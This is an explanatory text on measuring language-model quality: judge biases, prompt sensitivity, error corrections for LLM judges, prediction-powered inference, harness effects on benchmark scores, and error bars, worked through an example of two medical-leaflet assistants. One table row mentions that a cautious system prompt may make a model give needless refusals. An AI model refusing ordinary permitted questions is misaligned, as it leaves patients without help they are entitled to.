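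Reading a judge's explanations won't reliably expose its biases. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges by labeling one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapping the labels. On factual questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its explanations, and its rate still shifted by 32 points. All six judges are now old, and newer ones may do better. Evaluators can avoid this bias by removing dates, model names and other labels before the judge sees the answers.

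### Rewording the instructions or replacing the judge

The wording of a judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five wordings of each judge prompt on five models, covering 825 combinations of model, task, dataset and wording. Human annotators confirmed that the wordings asked for the same thing. For example, one asked whether a chatbot's reply was "understandable", and another asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend".

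When the judges scored the same answers five times with the same prompt, their agreement across runs was 0.89 on a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts. When the prompt was reworded, average agreement across wordings was 0.69 for faithfulness, 0.47 for correctness and 0.28 for overall quality on a ten-point scale. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The judges' agreement was also low (0.26 to 0.39) on yes-or-no questions about dialogue, even though these leave less room for inconsistency than a long scale. So the health service can't assume that its pass-or-fail verdicts are stable.

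Rewording the prompt sometimes changed which model came first. Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four models on 100 questions per task. Across different wordings of the prompt, 43.3% of the models' positions changed on a test of factual correctness, and none changed on a test of everyday dialogue. Models with similar scores swap places easily, so the difference between the tasks may partly reflect how close the models' scores were on each.

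No wording was clearly best. On three datasets with human scores, the best wording's correlation with those scores was at most 0.02 higher than the original's. The judge made about as many mistakes with each wording, but different ones, so averaging the five verdicts raised the correlation to about 0.54, from between 0.42 and 0.49 with the original wording.

Subasic and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, which accepts a verdict only if more than half the wordings produce it. The correlation is then between 0.55 and 0.63. But this rule drops the answers on which the wordings give conflicting verdicts, which are probably the hardest to score. When the researchers kept these answers and averaged their verdicts, the result was worse than simple averaging on two of the three datasets. The health service has to score every answer, so it should average across wordings or send the disputed answers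 to a pharmacist.

Running the same prompt repeatedly is less useful. Yang and colleagues took majority votes from Qwen3-1.7B on a benchmark of 419 pairs, and accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. The votes shared nearly all their errors (a correlation of at least 0.94), so when one vote was wrong, the majority usually was too. Errors were less correlated across votes from MiniMax models, but the correlation was still about 0.7.

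Replacing the judge can change scores even when the answers stay the same. Suppose a new version of the leaflet judge passes 95% of acceptable answers instead of 90%, with the same specificity. It would pass 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 82% of A's answers. This four-point rise equals A's original lead over B, and it would look like an improvement in A to anyone who compared the new score with last year's.

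A newer or larger judge is not always more accurate. In Yang and colleagues' tests, no release in the series from MiniMax M2 to M2.7 was reliably more accurate than the one before. Increasing Qwen3 from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters clearly improved accuracy on two of four datasets, but larger versions showed no further gain that passed their statistical checks. Evaluators should therefore record the judge's exact version and prompt and, if either changes, rescore the old answers and the calibration set before comparing results.

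### Correcting the judge's totals

If evaluators know a judge's error rates, they can use the share of answers it passes to estimate the share that are truly acceptable. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

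Let θ be the true share of acceptable answers, p the share that the judge passes, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge passes a share q₁ of the acceptable answers and 1 − q₀ of the unacceptable ones, so

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the denominator is 0.60. A's corrected score is (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 80%, and B's is (0.74 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 73.3%. The correction increases A's lead from 4 points to 6.7 because the judge's errors had shrunk the difference between the two models.

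The correction raises A's score and lowers B's because this judge's raw score is right on average only when 75% of answers are acceptable. At that rate, the judge fails as many good answers as it passes bad ones. At higher rates, it fails more good answers than it passes bad ones, so the raw score is too low. At lower rates, the raw score is too high.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad. A perfect judge has a J of 1. If a judge passes good and bad answers at the same rate, J is 0 and no formula can recover the true score, because the verdicts contain no information about quality.

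### How much precision the correction costs

A judge with a low J also produces imprecise corrected scores. The standard error of A's raw score (how far chance would typically move it) is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 400) = 2.1 points. The corrected score has a larger one, because dividing by J magnifies random variation and because the evaluators have only estimated the judge's error rates. With m₁ acceptable and m₀ unacceptable answers in the calibration set, and n answers that only the judge has scored, Lee and colleagues give

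SE² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

For A, with 100 calibration answers of each kind, this is

SE² = (0.000429 + 0.000084 + 0.000576) / 0.36 = 0.003025,

so the standard error is 5.5 points. Even if the evaluators knew the judge's error rates exactly, it would be 3.5 points. The raw score is more precise, but it is a precise estimate of how often the judge passes A's answers, and the health service wants to know how often they are acceptable.

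Most of the uncertainty from the calibration set comes from the acceptable answers, because A has far more of them. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a small pilot sample and then dividing the remaining labels unevenly. Under their rule, the calibration set for this judge would contain about 134 acceptable answers and 66 unacceptable ones, which would lower the standard error slightly, to 5.2 points.

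Finding the unacceptable answers can be the harder part. If only 20% of answers are unacceptable, pharmacists have to score about 500 to find 100 of them, and A has written only 400. The evaluators could instead put mistakes into some acceptable answers, for instance by deleting "not" from a warning. But a judge may notice a planted mistake more easily than a natural one, which would make its specificity look too high.

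### When one correction doesn't fit both models

The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the test answers as on the calibration answers. If they are the same for every model, evaluators can label one calibration set and reuse it, which saves a lot of work. But one model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Suppose A's wrong answers are fluent and quote the leaflet, so that the judge catches only half of them. Its specificity on A's answers is then 0.50, and A's corrected score is

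(0.78 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.40 = 70%.

If the original error rates still hold for B, its score remains 73.3%, so B is better. The evaluators could not have detected this from the raw scores, which haven't changed.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for the error from borrowing another model's calibration set. If evaluators correct A's score with error rates measured on B's answers, they overstate it by

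[θ_A(q₁,A − q₁,B) − (1 − θ_A)(q₀,A − q₀,B)] / J_B.

Here the sensitivities are equal and the specificities differ by −0.20, so the error is 0.30 × 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points, the difference between 80% and 70%. Because the error is divided by J, the same mismatch between the models causes a larger error when the judge is weak. Developers who train a model against a particular judge may create such a mismatch.

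Fiedler found a severe case in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Since the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler could compare every estimate with the truth. These are the results for biology:

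| | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Judge's raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 points |

(The corrected figures are medians from repeated resampling, so the leads can differ slightly from the gap between the columns.)

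Gemma was better, but Qwen had the higher raw score. The judge had passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's, and its J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction made the error much larger, because it divided the raw gap of −12.7 points by Qwen's J to get about −33. Fiedler's 95% interval ran from −49 to −19 points, so a reader would have been confident that Qwen was better.

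Giving each model its own correction removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, −63.5 to +52.8 points, was too wide to be useful. With a J of 0.09, the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

Some of the judge's apparent errors may come from the design of the test. The judge's instructions were to accept only accurate and sufficient reasoning, while the answer key credited any correct choice. If Gemma often chose correctly after weak reasoning, the judge may have been right to reject those responses. The mismatch is still a problem, though, because the scores were supposed to estimate accuracy. Other evaluators could make the same mistake if their rubric differs from the judge's instructions.

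Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. A clear difference rules out a shared correction, but the absence of a clear difference doesn't make a shared correction safe. On the mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, yet the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded a tie.

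The leaflet evaluators could easily miss a real difference too. Suppose they label 20 unacceptable answers from each model, and the judge's true specificity is 0.50 on A's and 0.70 on B's. The standard error of the measured difference would be about 0.15, almost as large as the 0.20 difference they need to detect.

### Combining the judge with a random sample

*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the raters' labels if they come from a random sample of the same model's answers. The method takes the judge's overall pass rate and adds the difference between the raters' pass rate and the judge's on the labelled sample. Suppose the judge passes 78% of 400 answers from A, and pharmacists then label 200 more. If the judge passes 76% of these and the pharmacists pass 79%, the judge was too strict by 3 percentage points, so the estimate is 78% + 3% = 81%.

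A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the raters' score and gives the judge less influence when its verdicts are less informative:

estimate = raters' pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the sample).

Setting λ to 0 removes the judge from this formula, and setting it to 1 gives the untuned method. The best value for the leaflet judge is about 0.37, which gives 79% + 0.37 × 2% = 79.7%.

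Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Their formulas give these standard errors for A, if 80% of its answers are acceptable and the pharmacists label 200 random answers beyond the 400 that only the judge scores:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 5.3 points |
| Untuned prediction-powered inference | 3.4 points |
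| Pharmacists' 200 labels alone | 2.8 points |
| PPI++ | 2.5 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does so badly because it uses the 200 labels only to measure the judge's errors. Those labels also measure A's pass rate directly, and PPI++ uses that information. Estimating the pass rate from the labels alone would be better than using either the Rogan–Gladen correction or the untuned method.

Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone, assuming a large calibration set and unlimited judge verdicts. If 80% of answers are acceptable and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.89 for the correction to do better. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another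 set of comparisons.

Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled answers have the same mix of acceptable and unacceptable answers as the rest. Suppose the evaluators used the earlier calibration set, with 100 acceptable answers and 100 unacceptable ones. The judge would pass 90 + 30 = 120 of the 200, or 60%, when only 50% are acceptable. The untuned method would subtract this 10-point difference from A's score, lowering it from 78% to 68%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 80%, as long as the judge's error rates on the two kinds of answer were the same in both sets.

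Even a random sample doesn't make the estimate reliable when the judge is very weak. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its 95% interval excluded the true lead. With such a poor judge, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled sample, which probably happened to favour Gemma. Its estimate for mathematics was much closer, putting Gemma 0.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

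The health service should therefore have pharmacists label a random sample of each model's answers, without telling them which model wrote which, and use PPI++ on each model separately. It shouldn't expect the judge to save much work. Without the judge, pharmacists would need to label about 258 answers to match the precision PPI++ achieves with 200 pharmacist labels, so the judge's 400 verdicts replace only about 58 pharmacist labels.

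A better judge would help more than extra verdicts from the current one. With 200 labels and unlimited verdicts from the current judge, the standard error would fall only to 2.3 points. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would reduce the standard error to 2.0 points with 400 verdicts. One way to improve the judge is to give it a reference answer, as in answer matching.

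## Measuring how much prompts and settings change the score

Even a perfect judge could only score the answers that A and B wrote, and those depend on how the evaluators asked the questions. Evaluators testing a spam filter have little left to decide once they have chosen the emails. To test a language model, they must also choose its settings and a *prompt template*, the fixed wording and layout they use for every question. A's 78% and B's 74% come from one template and one set of settings, and a different choice could change one or both scores.

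### Settings to fix before the test

Eight things can change an assistant's answers while the model and the questions stay the same, or appear to.

| Setting | What it controls | Possible effect on a leaflet answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | The wording and layout around each question | "Answer briefly" may remove a warning |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation | "Refer medical questions to a doctor" may cause needless refusals |
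| Examples | Sample questions and answers inside the prompt | The model may copy their length and tone |
| Temperature | How much chance affects the choice of each token | The same question may get a good answer once and a bad one later |
| Length limit | The most tokens the model may produce | The answer may stop before the warning |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model works through before it answers | Low effort may miss an interaction between two medicines |
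| Tools | Whether the model can, for example, search the web | A search may find a newer dose than the leaflet's |
| Model version | The exact release | An update may change the answers while the product keeps its name |

The length limit is a bigger problem than it looks, because a model's reasoning can use up the tokens before the answer begins. If an evaluator counts the resulting blanks as wrong answers, those marks reflect the limit rather than the quality of the model's answers. The health service should read a few dozen complete outputs from each model before it scores anything.

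### Up to 76 points between formats

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering in prompts, without changing their meaning. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on one task differed by 76 percentage points between two formats. Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. Using larger models or adding examples to the prompt did not eliminate the gap.

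Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two in a different format. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so using the same prompt for every model did not make the comparison fair. Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting the range of scores over several formats.

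All these models are now old. The main experiments used multiple-choice questions and classification tasks, and for most results the researchers checked which permitted answer the model rated most probable instead of scoring a written reply.

### Fragile models or rigid scoring

This method of scoring is currently disputed. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring and not from the models. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. Some of the multiple-choice templates labelled the options A to D and others 1 to 4, and several asked for the reply in a set phrase. Where they could, they scored each model both by fixed rules and by answer matching with a judge. For multiple-choice questions, the fixed rule was again to take the option to which the model gave the highest probability.

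On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the fixed rule ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order.

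The improvement was smaller elsewhere. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, it was 0.96 with either method, because the rules already accepted different ways of writing the same expression. So evaluators don't always need a judge, but they do need a scorer that accepts a right answer in an unexpected form. In the multiple-choice comparison, the judge scored written replies while the fixed rule scored probabilities, so some of the gain may come from letting the models write their answers.

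Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reached a gloomier conclusion with newer models. A single small change to the prompt altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Commercial models were affected as well. Averaged over six benchmarks, typos cost GPT-5 9.3 points, and random extra spaces cost Claude Opus 4.5 6.5 points. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

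| | Hua and colleagues | Romanou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four small open-weight models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Six Llama and Qwen models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Changes | Wording and layout of the template | Typos, dropped or split words, spacing, added phrases, paraphrases |
| Tasks | Three multiple-choice benchmarks and three with short written answers | Six multiple-choice benchmarks, plus mathematics and code for two models |
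| Scoring | Fixed rules and a judge | Mostly a program that reads an option letter from a marked place in the reply |

Much of the disagreement between *Brittlebench* and *Flaw or Artifact?* disappears when similar changes are compared. The paraphrases in *Brittlebench* are the closest match to the templates in *Flaw or Artifact?*, and even the most harmful kind lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points on average and no open-weight model's by more than 1.2. GPT-5 was an exception, losing 5.7 points, but it was running with minimal reasoning. Typos did far more damage, but the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of getting one, a higher rate than most patients would produce.

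The 63% figure also sounds more dramatic than it is, because it counts any change in the order of six models, even a swap between two neighbours that leaves the rank correlation at 0.94. Hua and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.92, but with four models the smallest possible change in order lowers the correlation to 0.80, so the order could still differ in about two out of five pairs of templates. In both studies, models with similar scores could change places.

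Scoring could explain some of the drop in accuracy in *Brittlebench*. A model that chooses the right option but puts it in the wrong place gets no credit, which is the kind of error Hua and colleagues describe. In a further analysis that left out replies the scoring program couldn't read, typos, dropped words and extra spaces together lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%, or from 93.0% to 90.6% when it reasoned step by step. In the main results, each of these changes alone lowered its accuracy by between 4.3 and 6.5 points. The comparison is rough because the main results start from a much lower baseline of 79%. Still, accuracy fell by two or three points even without the unreadable replies, so rigid scoring doesn't explain the whole drop.

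### What carries over to long answers

Neither study tested anything like advice to a patient. The written answers in *Flaw or Artifact?* were a phrase, a number or a single fact. Its results show that a judge with a reference answer can disregard differences in form when the content is short and settled. Two prompt templates may also produce leaflet answers that differ in content, and the judge should then give them different verdicts.

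The longest outputs in *Brittlebench* were programs. On HumanEval, changes to words cut the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%, mostly because the model copied the broken spelling into its code, which then failed to run. A patient can still understand text with a copied typo, so this result probably overstates the effect on ordinary prose. The mathematics results are harder to dismiss, because padding GSM8K prompts with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines changed which model scored higher. It cut Qwen 32B from 65.1% to 20.5% but Llama 3.3 70B only from 53.8% to 49.2%, so Qwen went from leading by 11 points to trailing by 29.

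Multiple-choice scores also don't measure the changes that matter most in long answers. For example, a template that asks for brevity can make a model leave a warning out of a long answer, but an option letter never includes a warning. Long answers may therefore be less sensitive to stray spaces than these benchmarks suggest, and more sensitive to instructions about length, tone and caution. Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its verdicts, which adds further uncertainty.

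### Separating hard questions from prompt effects

Romanou and colleagues also found that changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. This is the variance in whether individual answers are right or wrong, which they divide into a part due to the items and a part due to the prompts. The finding does not mean that half of the score depends on the prompt.

Give each answer a value Y, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For each item, let s be the share of prompts with which the model gets it right. Then

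Var(Y) = Var(s) + average of s(1 − s),

where the variance and the average on the right are taken over items. The first term is item difficulty. It is large when the model gets some items right with every prompt and others wrong with every prompt. The second term is the prompt effect. An item that is always right or always wrong adds nothing to it, and an item that is right half the time adds the most.

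Suppose A answers the 400 leaflet questions with five templates. It passes 256 questions every time, fails 64 every time, and passes each of the other 80 with three of the five templates. Its overall pass rate is (256 + 0.6 × 80) / 400 = 76%, so the total variance is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182. Only the results on those 80 questions, a fifth of the test, depend on the template, so the variance due to the prompt is 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.048. That is 26% of the total, and item difficulty accounts for the other 74%.

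In *Brittlebench*, the prompt's share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are upper limits because the researchers ran each prompt only once, so the method counts any variation in a model's answers to the same prompt as a prompt effect. The share also depends on how the researchers chose to change the prompts, and harsher changes would have raised it.

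Changing the prompt can affect the results on many questions but barely change the overall score, because the changes can cancel out. If exactly 48 of the 80 changeable questions passed with each template, A would score 76% all five times, but the prompt would still account for 26% of the variance. This is how one study can find stable averages while the other finds that prompts explain half the variance.

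The human ratings in *Flaw or Artifact?* hint at the same thing. Three students checked the answers given under all 12 prompt templates for 50 questions from each benchmark. The verdict was the same with every template for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond. For the rest, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, even with people doing the scoring. These changes may cancel out in the average a buyer needs, but they still matter to a patient who asks one question.

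### Five templates for the leaflet questions

In the leaflet test, the changes don't cancel out. The evaluators write four more templates, put all 400 questions to both models with each, and get these pass rates from the judge:

| Template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 75% | 80% | 71% | 76% | 76% |
| B | 74% | 76% | 75% | 74% | 76% | 75% |
| A's lead (points) | +4 | −1 | +5 | −3 | 0 | +1 |

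The first template, which the evaluators had used until now, happened to suit A. Across all five templates, A leads by an average of only one point. The five leads have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the standard error of their average is 3.4 / √5 = 1.5 points. That is larger than the average lead, so another five templates could easily put B ahead.

This standard error covers only the choice of template, not the choice of questions or the judge's mistakes. Its calculation assumes that the five templates are a random sample of those the service might reasonably have used, which is optimistic if one person wrote them all in the same style. The judge's error rates may also differ between templates, since a template that produces long answers could bring out a length bias that short answers didn't.

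Adding templates reduces the standard error slowly. To bring it down to half a point, the evaluators would need about 46 templates, and 36,800 answers if they put every question to both models with each template. They could instead write a large pool of templates and give each question one of them at random, using the same one for A and B. This takes no more answers than the original test, and no single wording can decide the result. But each template then gets too few questions for the evaluators to spot a bad one.

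A's scores also vary more than B's, ranging from 71% to 80% compared with 74% to 76%. A leads by four points on best scores but trails by three on worst scores. Comparing only best scores favours the model whose scores vary more, so the service should report each model's full range.

The evaluators should also find out why A drops to 71% on the fourth template. Perhaps the template asks for a single sentence and A leaves out the warning, which would make its answers worse. Or the template may lead A to use headings, and the judge may give answers with headings lower scores. Pharmacists could score a sample of A's answers from the first and fourth templates without knowing which template produced each one. If they find no difference in quality, the drop comes from how the judge scores the answers.

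### The same set-up for every model, or each model's best

The service controls its own template, so it could look for one that works well for each assistant and ignore the rest. Anyone who designs a benchmark has to decide whether to allow this, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how much that decision can affect scores. This benchmark, which is unrelated to ARC-Challenge, puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

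ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tests models in two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% with the adapter but only 62.7% with the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

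The set-up could also affect which model ranks first, because one model may gain more from an adapter than another. In ARC Prize's results table, GPT-6.2 scores 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. The table doesn't list the set-up used for each score, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the scores are comparable.

Settings can also interact, so testing them one at a time may mislead. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort:

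| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard set-up, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 points. With the adapter it made almost no difference, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the model scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. An evaluator who had tried only one of the set-ups would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about effort. The adapter's best run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

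There is a good case for testing every model with the same set-up. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains ARC Prize's reasoning that a simple, generic set-up makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer. A shared set-up also prevents a developer from gaining points by tuning for longer than its rivals. But a generic set-up may suit some models better than others. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was only 7.8%, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes to the set-up discarding the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI objected that its customers don't use the model that way, since commercial developers adapt their software to each model.

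Both sides have a point, because the standard score measures how well a model performs with limited help, while the adapted score measures what a customer could get from it. ARC Prize is right to measure both, but comparing a score from one set-up with a score from the other is a mistake. Many reports did this when GPT-6 Astra came out. They compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% as if the whole gap were due to the new model, and TNW admits that its own coverage did too.

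The health service is a customer, so it should mainly care about how each assistant performs with a template that suits it. That template is hard to find. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 prompts on three small open-weight models, using five random samples of questions from each of two benchmarks. Even with 200 questions per sample, pairs of samples had the same best prompt in at most 30% of cases.

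Choosing the wrong prompt may do little harm, because Du and colleagues found that the instability was mainly among prompts with similar average scores, while clearly bad prompts stayed at the bottom. They also tried choosing the prompt with the best average after a penalty for inconsistency. Over 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, this did better than choosing by the average alone in six, worse in four and equally well in eight. The penalty is easy to apply but is unlikely to help the service much.

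The greater risk is reporting the winning template's score on the same questions used to pick it. A's 80% on the third template is the highest of five results, so luck probably raised it, and A would likely score somewhat lower on new questions. The service should give A and B the same number of candidate templates, choose one for each model on a separate set of questions, and then run the real test once with those templates. It should also test both models on one shared template, so that readers can see how much of any lead depends on the tuning.

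## Calculating uncertainty and comparing two models

With the original template, the judge passed 312 of A's answers and 296 of B's. A different set of 400 questions would have produced different totals, and asking the same 400 again might have too. Evaluators can calculate how large these chance differences are likely to be, but they must first decide what the score is meant to estimate.

### These 400 questions or all questions like them

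*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind.

The distinction matters because generalized accuracy is more uncertain than benchmark accuracy. A's benchmark accuracy on these 400 questions can vary only because A may answer some of them differently next time. The estimate of its generalized accuracy, over all the questions patients might ask, also depends on whether the evaluators happened to pick easy ones. The results can therefore show a clear difference between two models in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

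Benchmark accuracy is the right measure when the benchmark contains every question that matters, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions. The health service needs generalized accuracy. The usual standard error (the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items) is valid for generalized accuracy. According to NIST's summary of the report, the same formula overstates the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy.

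Keller and colleagues also argue for *generalized linear mixed models*, a type of regression long used in other sciences. Here, the regression estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty, and uses the two to predict the chance of a correct answer. It treats the questions as a random draw from a larger population. They tried it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, it gave about the same scores as simple averages, with narrower intervals around them.

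The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, usually including the assumption that question difficulties follow a bell curve. The leaflet test might violate that assumption, because its 320 simple and 80 complex questions could form two separate groups. The evaluators could add question type to the regression and check whether the remaining difficulties look reasonable. For comparing two models on 400 questions, though, simpler methods are easier to explain and need fewer assumptions.

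The regression is more useful for finding odd questions. On GPQA Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty ratings. Either different questions are hard for people and language models, or the writers' ratings were poor.

### What repeated answers can reduce

A spam filter normally gives the same email the same label every time, so the choice of emails is the main source of chance variation in its score. A language model may also pass a question today and fail it tomorrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of noise. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

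(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n.

This is the same split that separated question difficulty from prompt effects, but with repeated answers instead of reworded prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts *data noise* and *prediction noise*. Adding questions reduces both, but repeating the same questions reduces only prediction noise.

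Miller works through a case in which a model's chance of passing a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Repeated answers shrink the standard error as follows:

| Answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error, compared with one answer | 100% | 82% | 71% | 63% | 58% |

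Collecting four answers to each question instead of one would reduce the standard error to 71% of its original value. Collecting the same total number of answers from four times as many questions, with one answer each, would halve it. Adding questions is therefore better unless they are expensive to write.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that asking each MMLU question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of spending the same budget first on more questions and then on more prompt wordings.

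The benefit of repeating each question depends on the task. NIST's summary compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about data tables, results were fairly consistent for each question but differed more between questions. On problems about logical fallacies, results varied more between attempts at the same question, so repeated answers would help more there.

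If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and no written reasoning, an evaluator can read off the probability the model gives to the correct letter, which removes the prediction noise completely. This doesn't work for free text, because there is no single probability to read off for whether the model will write an acceptable paragraph about a missed tablet.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. For example, a model's chance of being right might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong otherwise. This removes the prediction noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single answer is 1/4 in both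 cases, but at a temperature of zero, averaging repeated answers can't reduce any of it.

Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a programming benchmark. Total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it was data noise at 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8.

A lower temperature can also change the score itself. If the model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, its average score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. The health service should test A and B at the temperature it will use with patients.

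### Pairing the answers by question

The simplest way to compare A and B is to treat their scores as results from two separate tests. The variances then add up, and the standard error of the 4-point gap is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 400 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 400) = 3.0 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so here it runs from −1.9 to +9.9 points. If the evaluators repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true gap. When an interval excludes zero, researchers call the difference *statistically significant*.

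This calculation wastes information, because A and B answered the same questions:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 266 | 46 |
| A fails | 30 | 58 |

The models got the same result on 324 questions. Their gap of 16 comes entirely from the other 76, of which A won 46 and B won 30. As shares of the 400 questions, these wins are 0.115 and 0.075. The variance of the difference on a single question is the sum of the two shares minus the square of their difference:

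0.115 + 0.075 − (0.115 − 0.075)² = 0.188.

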